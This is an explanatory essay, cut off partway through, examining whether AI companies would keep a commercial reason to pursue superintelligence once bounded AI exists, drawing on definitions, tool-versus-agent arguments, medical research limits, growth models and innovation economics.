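# Whether companies would still have a commercial reason to pursue superintelligence once powerful bounded AI exists

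## The claim and its terms

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of mental work. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a 2025 appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Some writers doubt that profit will motivate the companies to go that far. AI well short of superintelligence could help cure diseases, invent materials and do most office work, and a company selling it might already earn more money than it could find uses for.

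The claim is that once powerful bounded AI exists, companies will have no commercial reason to pursue superintelligence, so the commercial pursuit of it will end by itself. For example, suppose a company whose AI designs drugs and handles claims, contracts and bookkeeping for thousands of other firms earns $100 billion a year after costs. Its researchers propose a new system that would be more capable than every chemist, lawyer and manager put together, but would cost a great deal to build and might escape human control. According to the claim, the company has no commercial reason to build it, because its drugs and office services already sell and will keep bringing in money with the AI it has.

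Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "AI of this sort" means, and the vocabulary is a mess.

### The terms

Most definitions of superintelligence derive from one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a game-theory paper about rival states, adapts it to mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Small changes in wording can greatly change which systems qualify. The *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The press release for that statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that AI outperform all humans on most cognitive tasks. An AI that beat every accountant, radiologist and programmer but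 could neither run a company nor devise a new theory might meet the press release's definition but would not meet the *Statement*'s. The claim needs the stricter definition, because under the looser one a company could reach superintelligence just by building AI that is very good at office work.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper, formally draws a similar distinction. It calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. An AI is superintelligent only if its whole profile of abilities, including skill at coordination, dominates every possible mixture of human profiles. An AI could therefore do each specialist's job better than the specialist and still not be superintelligent.

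Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) take this to imply high autonomy and the ability to do most economically valuable remote work, and they warn that other authors use the term differently. For example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reserves the term "full" AGI in *Keep the Future Human* for systems at or above top expert level in essentially every mental task, a standard that no single human meets. He also mentions that, according to leaked documents, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft equated AGI with AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

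Transformative AI is defined by its effects, whatever kind of system produces them. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies the term to AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That threshold is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution shifted them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Limited AI could still meet the threshold. One of Open Philanthropy's examples is a system that speeds up technology enormously by reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but lacks many other human abilities. AI would also qualify if it could do the tasks behind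 most of the world's full-time jobs, unaided and at roughly human cost.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative AI more narrowly, as machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. Such an AI could hardly be bounded, so anyone who says that bounded AI will transform the economy must be using the broader definition.

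Tool AI helps people with tasks and leaves goals and decisions to them. An agent plans and acts over many steps with little human direction. Growiec and colleagues give the idea of a tool an economic form. They combine human mental work H with AI into a total

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω),

where β sets the weight of the human part and ω sets how easily one input stands in for the other. With ω below zero, AI is a tool. It raises output, but scarce human work holds the gains back however much AI there is. With ω above zero, AI can do the work alone, and growth runs on until it hits a shortage of computers and robots. In both cases the share of income that goes to AI software itself eventually shrinks towards zero. The difference lies in who collects instead: workers keep a stable share in the tool economy, while the owners of computers and robots take nearly everything in the other.

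Bounded AI is AI that its makers deliberately limit to keep it below superintelligence, no matter how valuable it is. The limit can apply to four things.

| Limit on | An AI inside the limit | Could it replace most labour? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area | Designs drugs and knows nothing of law or logistics | No, most jobs lie outside its field |
| Autonomy | Works in any field, but a person sets each goal and approves each step | No, someone has to sit with it |
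| Generality | Translates documents on any subject and does nothing else | No, most jobs mix many tasks and keep adding new ones |
| Overall ability | Does any office job alone, about as well as a good employee | Yes |

Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate axes, and argues that humans are so effective because they combine all three. An AI with the same combination could replace people on a large scale. To take over most jobs, it would have to work across subjects, act without supervision and learn tasks it wasn't trained for. A company selling such a system has already given up three of the four possible bounds. Only its level of ability then separates it from superintelligence, and that is a difference of degree. The company could try to avoid this by selling thousands of narrow systems, one for each trade, but together they would still cover the economy.

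The company in the example above sells both a drug designer and a universal office worker, which are bounded in quite different ways. Readers can easily confuse these rows of the table and imagine a single bounded AI that combines the modest safety problems of the drug designer with the income from the universal office worker.

A company may use the word "superintelligence" for what is really bounded AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), who heads Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company would build a "superintelligence" that tends towards single domains and has restricted autonomy. His main example is a system that solved 85 per cent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s diagnostic case challenges, where human doctors reach about 20 per cent at most. This system is bounded AI, even though it far outperforms doctors. Suleyman is a rare executive who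 argues for a bound, which he hopes will bring "almost all the benefits" of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) nonetheless interpreted the announcement as a bid to catch up in a crowded race for AGI.

### The five premises

For the company in the example to stop, and for superintelligence to go unbuilt as a result, five things have to be true.

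1. Most of the money lies below superintelligence. Labour costs are a substantial part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions of dollars a year, as *Keep the Future Human* points out. Aguirre ties that prize to AGI that replaces workers one for one, and reports that AI companies expect customers to pay far less for tools that merely make workers more productive. The premise is therefore easier to believe of AI bounded only in overall ability than of a tool.

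2. A company can keep that money while standing still. Customers must not leave, and prices must not collapse, when it stops improving its models. A competitor does not have to overtake the company to break this premise. A cheaper copy of the same AI would do.

3. Rivals would not gain by going on. If a stronger system would let a rival take the market, the company must follow or lose. Suleyman concedes that there is a "collective action problem" here, since less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than his own.

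4. No motive other than profit is strong enough. Aguirre thinks one is: he holds that companies and nations are chasing the power to decide who gets the fruits of AI and how people use them.

5. Bounded AI does not itself lead past its bound. An AI that writes software and runs experiments can also do AI research. Customers who tire of approving every step will ask for more autonomy, and the company has every reason to sell it to them. A bound that gives way one profitable feature at a time could leave the company with a superintelligence that nobody ever decided to build.

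If the premises about money, standing still and rivals all hold, the company has no commercial reason to keep pursuing superintelligence. It might still do so out of ambition, or drift there through its own products, and the last two premises rule out these possibilities. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about one in three. They are probably not independent, because a market in which companies can safely stand still is also likely to be one in which rivals gain little by pushing on. That would raise the figure somewhat.

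### Total value and marginal gain

Whether a company should take the next step in capability depends on the marginal gain, meaning what the step adds to income, compared with what the step costs. Its existing income doesn't affect the decision, because it earns that income either way. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year, and the next step would add $10 billion a year and cost $5 billion a year. Taking the step would raise its earnings to $105 billion. A company earning $1 trillion should take this step too, and a company earning only $1 billion should refuse one that adds $10 billion and costs $15 billion.

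The first premise is therefore not enough to establish the claim. Even if Suleyman is right that bounded AI delivers almost all the benefits, the remainder could still be worth more than it costs to reach. He himself writes that an open-ended superintelligence would be more valuable than anything people have ever known.

The gains also don't have to shrink as AI improves. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, a forum comment that makes a similar claim to the one examined here, includes a counterpoint. The best software product often earns disproportionately more than its rivals, so raising a model's performance from 97 to 98 per cent might greatly increase profits even if going from 96 to 97 did almost nothing. This mechanism is familiar, though the comment's example, a best search engine a hundred times as profitable as the second best, is a rough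 figure given in passing.

Profit alone would stop the company only if further steps cost more than they brought in. Even that may not be enough if the company looks ahead. Suppose the next step costs $15 billion and brings in $10 billion, while the one after it costs $15 billion and brings in $40 billion. The first step loses money on its own, but together they bring in $50 billion for $30 billion. A company that trusts those estimates will take both steps if it can pay for them until the second brings in money. An income of $100 billion makes that easier, so in this case the wealth that bounded AI generates counts against the claim.

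A large income favours stopping only when the next step puts that income at risk. Suppose the earlier step, which adds $10 billion and costs $5 billion, also has a probability p of wiping out the company's whole income. Taking it is then worth (1 − p) × 110 − 5 billion dollars on average, compared with $100 billion for staying put, so the company should stop if p exceeds about 4.5 per cent. For a company earning $1 trillion, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent.

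Loss of control is the obvious way for such a disaster to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that when governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, racing offers "no meaningful marginal gain" and both sides pause. In their model, governments pause because they fear ruin, not because they are satisfied with their existing wealth. A company also has less reason to fear catastrophe than the world does, because its shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while everyone else could lose far more.

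### The prediction and the judgement

The prediction that companies will stop pursuing superintelligence can be true even if the judgement that nobody has a good reason to continue is false, and vice versa. People who hold one view often sound as if they hold the other.

Several signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* judge superintelligence unnecessary. In the remarks that Hardin collects, the actor Stephen Fry sees "simply no need" for it, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls it "completely unnecessary" because controllable tools can deliver the benefits of AI more reliably. The statement they signed calls for a prohibition, which suggests that they don't expect companies to stop voluntarily. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, goes further and denies that Anthropic and OpenAI can create superintelligence.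 Even if he is right, the companies could still believe that the attempt is profitable and keep spending on it for years.

The prediction can also be true even if the judgement is false, because a company collects only part of the value of what it invents. Suppose a superintelligence could be made safe and would end a disease whose sufferers have no money, or produce basic science that anyone could copy for free. The next step might then cost the company more than it would earn, even if that step were worth a great deal to everyone else. The company would stop, and a government might have good reason to pay for the work.

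## How much value bounded AI offers

Nobody has measured whether most of the money to be made from AI can be made without superintelligence, because nobody has had both bounded AI and superintelligence to sell. There are only arguments about what customers need, detailed analyses of particular fields such as medicine, and economic models whose most important numbers are guesses. Most of this work compares tools with agents, which differ in autonomy. It is much less relevant to overall ability, the limit that matters to a company hoping to replace labour.

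### Services in place of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case that customers don't need an all-purpose agent. People want a translation, a diagnosis or a working program, and an AI system is valuable because it delivers one of these services. Different services call for different abilities, so suppliers can build them as separate products, including one that develops new services. If a shipping firm wants software to plan its container loads and none exists, the development service builds it. The collection grows until it covers nearly every task, without anyone needing a single agent that pursues its own goals. In Drexler's words, AGI agents therefore offer "no compelling value". Separate services are also easier to control, because people can have them compete and check one another's work.

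Drexler argues against building one powerful agent. He supports a bound on autonomy, and perhaps on the generality of each system, but not on overall ability. He expects AI services to reach what he calls a superintelligent level, and gives language translation as an example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. If the services together outdid the best humans at almost every kind of mental work, they would amount to a superintelligence even though no single product was one. A company that accepted his argument would give up on building one powerful agent but keep improving every service it sold.

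He revisited the argument in 2023, after large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) had changed the field. He had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, but a single general model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this partly supported his argument, because people could easily fit a general model to a narrow role. However, language models made his claim that a single system with broad abilities would be more complicated to build than a collection of services much less convincing. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful, unified agents were worth more, and he attributed the continuing interest in them to inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and bragging rights. But even he, their best-known critic, thought somebody would probably build them anyway.

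The physicist Max Tegmark makes a related case for tool AI. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports his view that controllable tools could bring transformative advances in health care, climate and economic development without the existential risks of unbounded AGI. Aguirre's separation of autonomy, generality and intelligence helps explain how. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable in one subject and has almost no autonomy, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. But according to Aguirre, AI companies expect to earn far less from tools than from systems that replace workers.

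### What autonomy adds

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous researcher Gwern argues that agents perform better than tools and cost less. The essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which calculates a route, displays it and leaves the driving to the user.

The economic half of the reply rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As some steps in a process get faster, the slowest step takes up more of the total time, and speeding up the others saves little. In a process run by good AI, the slowest step is usually the person's. Suppose an AI drafts a decision on an insurance claim in one minute and an employee spends ten minutes checking it. Making the AI ten times faster would cut the total from 11 minutes to just over 10, while removing the check would cut it to one minute. So the better the tool becomes, the more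 its owner gains by turning it into an agent that acts without this check.

People may also stop adding anything to the AI's work. Gwern points to "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human's mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and the human's remaining job was largely to prepare openings.

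The reply also argues that autonomy makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up, while a pure tool cannot. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act and do just as well, and it does better where acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back, and that it runs long enough for its gains to outweigh the losses from learning by trial and error. Even then, the proof doesn't show whether the agent is better by 1 per cent or by a factor of a hundred, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to build one.

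Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist. So far, AI companies have been making their systems more agentic because "it makes business sense" and users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence.

All this is a strong argument against limiting an AI's autonomy, but it gives very little reason not to limit its overall ability. The insurer saves its ten minutes once the AI is as reliable as a competent claims handler, and the AI doesn't also have to be smarter than every actuary in the world. A company could accept the economic half of the reply in full and still stop well short of superintelligence, though it would lose the safety of having a person approve each step.

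One reader replied to the 2023 update on services that an owner could tell an agent simply to earn money by any means, with little or no supervision. The reader conceded that a full set of services would meet every need of the productive economy, but said it would not do this for an individual who wants a bigger bank balance. This is a good point, because an activity can be very profitable without adding much to economic output. A trading program that reacts to news a fraction of a second before its rivals can earn a fortune while producing almost nothing of value to the economy. Success in trading, litigation or negotiation depends on being better than the other side, so matching a competent professional isn't enough. Ability beyond the human level could therefore remain profitable in these markets, and estimates based on national output miss most of that income.

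### Medicine

The physician Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, argues that medicine does not lack intelligence. Her 2026 essay, which she discussed in the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, disputes a frequent claim by supporters of superintelligence, that it will cure cancer. By some estimates, the time medical knowledge takes to double has fallen from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days now, yet the number of new treatments that regulators approve has stayed flat. There are already more scientists than lab benches and research budgets can support.

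Her other main argument is that AI lacks the data it would need to cure cancer. AI reads mammograms well because hospitals hold large numbers of images that radiologists have labelled. It can predict whether a new compound will be toxic because chemists have libraries of compounds with known effects in people. For much the same reason, it can help surgeons judge whether they have removed a whole tumour. Small firms and universities built these systems, each for one purpose. No such dataset exists for cancer as a whole, because cancer varies between patients and within a single tumour, and it changes over time. The missing data would have to be "grown, imperfectly, at the pace of natural aging", according to Transformer's *Why AI Won’t Cure Cancer Anytime Soon*. The summary in Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* lists misaligned incentives as another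 obstacle.

The argument from flat approvals is weaker than it looks. Medical knowledge here means the volume of findings, and there can be many findings but too few people who can tell which ones matter. Approvals also depend on regulation and cost. The examples of narrow AI are stronger evidence because these bounded systems already do useful medical work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds that better minds would achieve a great deal. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task benefits from more intelligence when everything else stays the same. An air force with no spare planes gains nothing from hiring another pilot, and a laboratory may likewise be short of something other than intelligence. Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world,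 data, the predictability of the system under study, human constraints such as law and habit, and the laws of physics.

He nevertheless thinks that returns in biology are high. Perhaps one major discovery a year, typically a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress, and he believes that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make these discoveries, and that many came years later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If experiments had been the only constraint, somebody should have realised this sooner. This is a reasonable inference from one case, although any discovery can look overdue in hindsight.

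The disagreement is largely about whether medicine is short of experiments or short of people who know which experiments to run. Both sides accept that trials take time. Amodei has speculated that trials of AI-designed drugs might take a year. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the biggest barriers are rarely a lack of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *F Cancer* that he expects AI's main near-term contribution to be better tools for people.

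If Javorsky is right, bounded AI runs into the same obstacles as superintelligence. Suppose a drug needs one year of design and seven years of testing. A bounded AI that cuts the design to a month saves 11 months. A superintelligence that cuts it to a minute saves about one more month. The obstacles therefore reduce both the total value of AI in medicine and the marginal gain from improving it. Only the marginal gain matters to the decision, so the medical case favours stopping at bounded AI. This would change if a superintelligence could pick drugs that rarely fail, because failed trials waste far more time than slow design.

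Amodei's tenfold figure doesn't show what bounded AI could do either. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. That is close to superintelligence, if not already there. He expects the gains to taper off beyond that level. In a footnote to his essay, he predicts that AI will help to build still more powerful AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because returns to intelligence decrease. One reader discussing the footnote in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that a smarter AI wouldn't find a way to speed up the remaining obstacles or get round them. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to find ways round many of them over time.

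### Returns to intelligence in numbers

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones addresses Amodei's question with a quantitative model. He treats research as many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. How fast a field advances on a given budget depends on three things: the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

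A parameter θ represents the last of these. At θ = 1 the tasks average out, so strong performance on one makes up for slowness at another. At θ = −1 they combine as a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law. A car's average speed works the same way. If half the route is a traffic jam, the trip will be slow however fast the car goes on the other half. An earlier study estimated θ separately for hundreds of fields and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field, though it relied on differences between human researchers, not between machines.

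In his main examples Jones lets machines start with half of all research tasks and a third of the spending. Suppose that machines then become λ times as productive, and that AI takes over human tasks until people do only a fraction ρ of what they did before. With θ = −1, his formula for the resulting speed-up simplifies to

[(2 − ρ)/(3√λ) + 2ρ/3]^(−2).

The following table applies it to several cases. Each entry is the factor by which the rate of progress rises.

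| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80 per cent | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

If people keep all their present tasks, even infinitely productive machines would only slightly more than double the rate of progress. The real limit is probably lower, because intelligence can't replace many of the machines, such as microscopes and particle accelerators. Jones finds that if AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, it can raise the rate of progress by at most 44 per cent. He concludes that a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however brilliant it is. Even millions of brilliant AIs in a data centre would fall short if most of the work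 had to happen in a laboratory.

How much a company would gain from making its bounded AI cleverer depends on how much of the work the AI already does. Where people keep all their tasks, going from machines that are ten times better to perfect ones adds only about a third to the rate of progress, but where AI has taken over 80 per cent of human tasks, the same improvement multiplies the rate almost sixfold. A company that has bounded its AI's subject area or autonomy therefore has little reason to make it much cleverer, while one whose AI does almost everything, and is bounded only in overall ability, has a great deal to gain. This second kind of bounded AI also earns the most, so it has the best chance of satisfying a company even though it gives the company the most reason to continue.

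This doesn't settle the matter, because "better" in the model means more output from each unit of machinery, so cheap and fast copies of an ordinary AI researcher could produce some of the gains in the right-hand columns. Jones also expects the gains to vary by field, from enormous in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, to modest in drug development and particle physics. For quantities that grow exponentially, such as income per person, he expects the initial burst to fade as further progress gets harder.

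Research is also a small market, at around 3 per cent of the economy. Employers spend much more on wages for office work in general, so a company that sells AI for that work has a much larger market. Faster research might eventually benefit everyone more than cheaper paperwork would, but most of that benefit would go to people who never pay the AI company.

### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma compares AI tools with AI agents by modeling a whole economy from 2025 to 2045 in two scenarios with the same starting point. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can multiply and do people's jobs at least as well as they can.

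Output in Agent World follows a standard formula,

Y = K^0.35 × [A × (L + qN)]^0.65,

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and q is how many average workers one agent is worth. Tool World uses the same formula without the qN term, so its workforce grows only as fast as the human population.

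The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy owns. The economy invests between 0.3 and 10 per cent of its output in hardware each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15 per cent a year until it reaches a hundredth of its 2025 level. Sytsma is very unsure how many agents each unit of hardware can support, so he lets that number vary a thousandfold. Starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit also rises as hardware gets cheaper, which represents AI helping to build more AI.

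Ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so the number of researchers has to keep growing to sustain technological progress. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive. In Agent World, AI agents do research themselves, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain numbers afresh each time.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
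|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World's economy grows faster than Tool World's by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points at the median. In different places, the study describes Agent World's economy in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. The detailed results give 3.55 times, which rounds to 3.6. "Nearly four" is closer to the comparison with an economy that has no AI.

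Even the average ratio of 3.55 overstates the typical difference. Twenty years of growth at the median rates would make Agent World only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World. The average is higher because Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs. A single run with a ratio of 1,000 adds 1 to an average over 1,000 runs. A company planning for the typical outcome should expect Agent World to be about two-thirds larger, with a small chance that it is vastly larger.

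In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows faster than Agent World, by an average of a tenth of a percentage point a year. Sytsma explains that agents in these runs are inefficient and short of hardware. His equation for research in Agent World probably contributes too, because it leaves out the boost that human researchers get from AI tools in Tool World, and these runs have too few agents to make up for it.

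The growth varies strongly with how completely agents take over research. Agent World gains little when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers. When they make up more than 90 per cent, its lead in annual growth exceeds 30 percentage points by 2045, although the study gives lower figures elsewhere. Agents dominate research in the runs where hardware is plentiful and agents are cheap. Those conditions would raise growth in any case, so the result is not in itself a reason to automate research completely.

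### What would justify forgoing Agent World

Sytsma also asks how large the other benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. He adds up each world's output through 2045, discounting future output by 8 per cent a year. A planner who hardly minds risk would be indifferent between the two worlds if the other benefits were worth 23 per cent of Tool World's total discounted output. For a very cautious planner, the figure is 10 per cent. That total is about 12 times the output of 2025, so these percentages come to 2.8 and 1.2 times that year's GDP.

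The sums are modest because the two economies take 10 to 15 years to diverge clearly, and discounting reduces the value of later gains. The cautious planner asks for less because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few lucky runs. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP. In the median run, having agents become able to multiply a year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP.

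These figures measure only the benefits of Agent World, because Sytsma's model assumes, as he acknowledges, that agents never cause a disaster or escape control. If the model also included a chance that Agent World wipes out all output at the start, a rough calculation suggests that his least cautious planner should reject Agent World once that chance exceeds about one in ten. Under the same formula, planners with a risk aversion of 1 or more, which covers every other case he reports, would accept no such chance.

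### The missing third world

At first sight, the model's results are strong evidence against the idea that bounded AI is enough. Tool World ends up 3 per cent richer than an economy without AI, while Agent World ends up 268 per cent richer, so tools capture about 1 per cent of the available gain. Measured by median growth rates, they capture about 5 per cent.

Part of the reason is that Sytsma assumes tools help researchers but do nothing directly for accountants, nurses or programmers. Yet he cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 per cent in various occupations and tasks. If every worker gained just 14 per cent, output under his production formula would immediately rise by about 9 per cent, three times the whole benefit of Tool World in 2045. Applying results from particular jobs to every job is generous, but leaving them out altogether undervalues the tools.

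More importantly, AI cannot replace labour in Tool World, but an AI that replaces office workers and is no cleverer than they are is still bounded. Sytsma's model places such an AI in Agent World. He assumes that an agent does the work of one to ten average workers, where ten represents an agent working around the clock at about twice human productivity. Nothing in that range requires superintelligence at ordinary work. His formula multiplies the number of agents by the productivity of each, so a million agents that each do the work of ten people produce as much as ten million that each do the work of one. Of his uncertain inputs, the number of agents that a unit of hardware supports best predicted the gap between the two worlds, followed by investment in hardware and the agents' skill at research. The agents' productivity at ordinary work mattered much less, although he also varied it over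 a much narrower range.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what bounded AI could achieve if it were free to replace people. If there were as many agents as human workers, each no better than an average worker and none doing research, output would rise by 57 per cent before any extra investment in buildings and machines. That is close to the whole gap between Tool World and Agent World at median growth rates. The estimate assumes that an agent can fully substitute for a person in any job. If agents and people need each other, scarce human workers would limit output, as they do in the tool economy of Growiec and colleagues. Sytsma notes that studies of present AI suggest that AI and people do need each other.

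On this evidence, the first premise is false for tools but could well be true, in the typical case, for AI that is bounded only in overall ability. The largest gains come from the rare runs in which growth explodes, where the agents' research skill matters a good deal. A company that cares about those outcomes has a reason to continue even if bounded AI already provides most of the gains it can expect in an ordinary future. The model also leaves out companies. It measures what an economy produces, and how much of that an AI company could keep depends on what its competitors charge for the same work.

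## What happens to a company that stops improving its models

How long a company that stops at bounded AI keeps its income depends on what else its customers can buy. Economists have long studied a version of this problem, asking when a company that already leads its market gains from inventing something better. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different things about what happens to the company if it does nothing.

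### A monopolist with nothing to fear

The economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what a monopolist and an outside inventor would each gain from an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. The monopolist already sells the product, while the outsider would charge a competitive industry to use the invention. If the monopolist earns P now and would earn P′ with the invention, it gains only P′ − P. The outsider has no existing profit to lose and, if the invention cuts costs far enough, collects all of P′. Economists call this the replacement effect, because much of what the monopolist sells with the invention replaces what it sold before.

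Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist maximizes its profit at 400 by charging 80. An invention that cuts the unit cost to 50 would raise its profit to 625, a gain of 225, while an outsider with the same invention could collect 400 in royalties. An invention that cuts the unit cost to 10 would raise the monopolist's profit by 1,625 and earn the outsider 2,025.

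The outsider's advantage is 78 per cent for the small invention and only 25 per cent for the large one. Arrow proves that, in general, this percentage shrinks as inventions get bigger, and that the absolute advantage never exceeds the monopolist's original profit. If superintelligence would multiply a company's profit by 100, the old profit it replaced would be 1 per cent of the new. So the replacement effect is a good reason to skip a slightly better model, but it does little to discourage a company from building superintelligence.

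Arrow assumes that nobody else can invent, so his monopolist is also safe from newcomers. He adds that a temporary monopoly is closer to competition for his purposes when it comes from an earlier innovation and newcomers can challenge it with innovations of their own. An AI company that leads because it has the best current model has this kind of temporary monopoly, so Arrow's result gives it little reason to stop improving its models.

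### Moving first

In *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery concluded that a monopolist facing rivals has a reason to outspend them to win a patent, even if it is worse at research than they are (summarised in Salant, *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, 1982). A newcomer that won the patent would gain only the profits of a new competitor, but the monopolist would also protect the profits it already has.

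A hypothetical company earns $10 billion a year from bounded AI. The next model would raise its income to $14 billion a year and cost $6 billion a year. If nobody else will build that model, the company would spend $6 billion to gain $4 billion, so it stops. But if a rival would otherwise launch the model, earn $8 billion and leave the company with $3 billion, the company continues, because moving first lets it earn $14 billion instead of $3 billion, a gain of $11 billion for the same $6 billion. The threat is credible because the rival's $8 billion also exceeds the cost.

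| Company's income after costs | Company builds the next model | Company stops |
|---|---|---|
| No rival would build it | 8 | 10 |
| A rival would otherwise build it | 8 | 3 |

The company would also outbid the rival, because the model is worth 11 to the company and 8 to the rival. The values differ because a single seller earns 14, while two competing sellers would earn 11 in total.

The decision depends heavily on the assumption that the company would earn 3 while a rival sold the better model. If it could still earn more than 8, it would do better to stop and let the rival go ahead. A company that can keep over 80 per cent of its income after falling behind therefore has no need to pre-empt its rivals.

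Salant objects that the winner of a patent can sell it. A rival that is better at research could then develop the model and sell it to the company, which wouldn't have to race at all. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, objects that nobody knows when research will succeed. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger and invests less. Either objection might explain why the leading company doesn't build the next model itself, but a challenger then builds it instead, so both give little reason to expect superintelligence to go unbuilt.

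A bigger difficulty in applying the theory to AI is that no patent covers a level of ability. Rivals can build an equally good model by other means, so the company that moves first gains only a head start. If rivals eventually match the new model and the company's income then drops to 3 anyway, the head start would have to last about 55 per cent of the time over which the company pays for the model. That is about six and a half months if the model has to pay for itself within a year.

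### Escaping close competitors

The company may have good reason to continue even if no rival is about to overtake it, because several rivals selling the same thing can be just as ruinous. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, model industries in which two firms lower their costs one step at a time. A firm that is one step ahead earns a profit of π, and the firm behind it earns nothing. Two level firms earn half of π each if they collude fully, and nothing if they fight a price war. Let Δ be the share of π that a level firm would gain by getting ahead, which is a half under full collusion and 1 in a price war. Each level firm then innovates at a rate of

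n = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h,

where h is the rate at which a firm that has fallen behind catches up by copying, without doing any research.

Fiercer competition makes firms that are level with each other innovate more, because it reduces what they earn while level but not the profit from getting ahead. If there is no free copying, a move from full collusion to a price war raises a level firm's rate of innovation by 41 per cent. A firm that has already fallen behind innovates about 20 per cent less, because catching up would only bring it into the price war.

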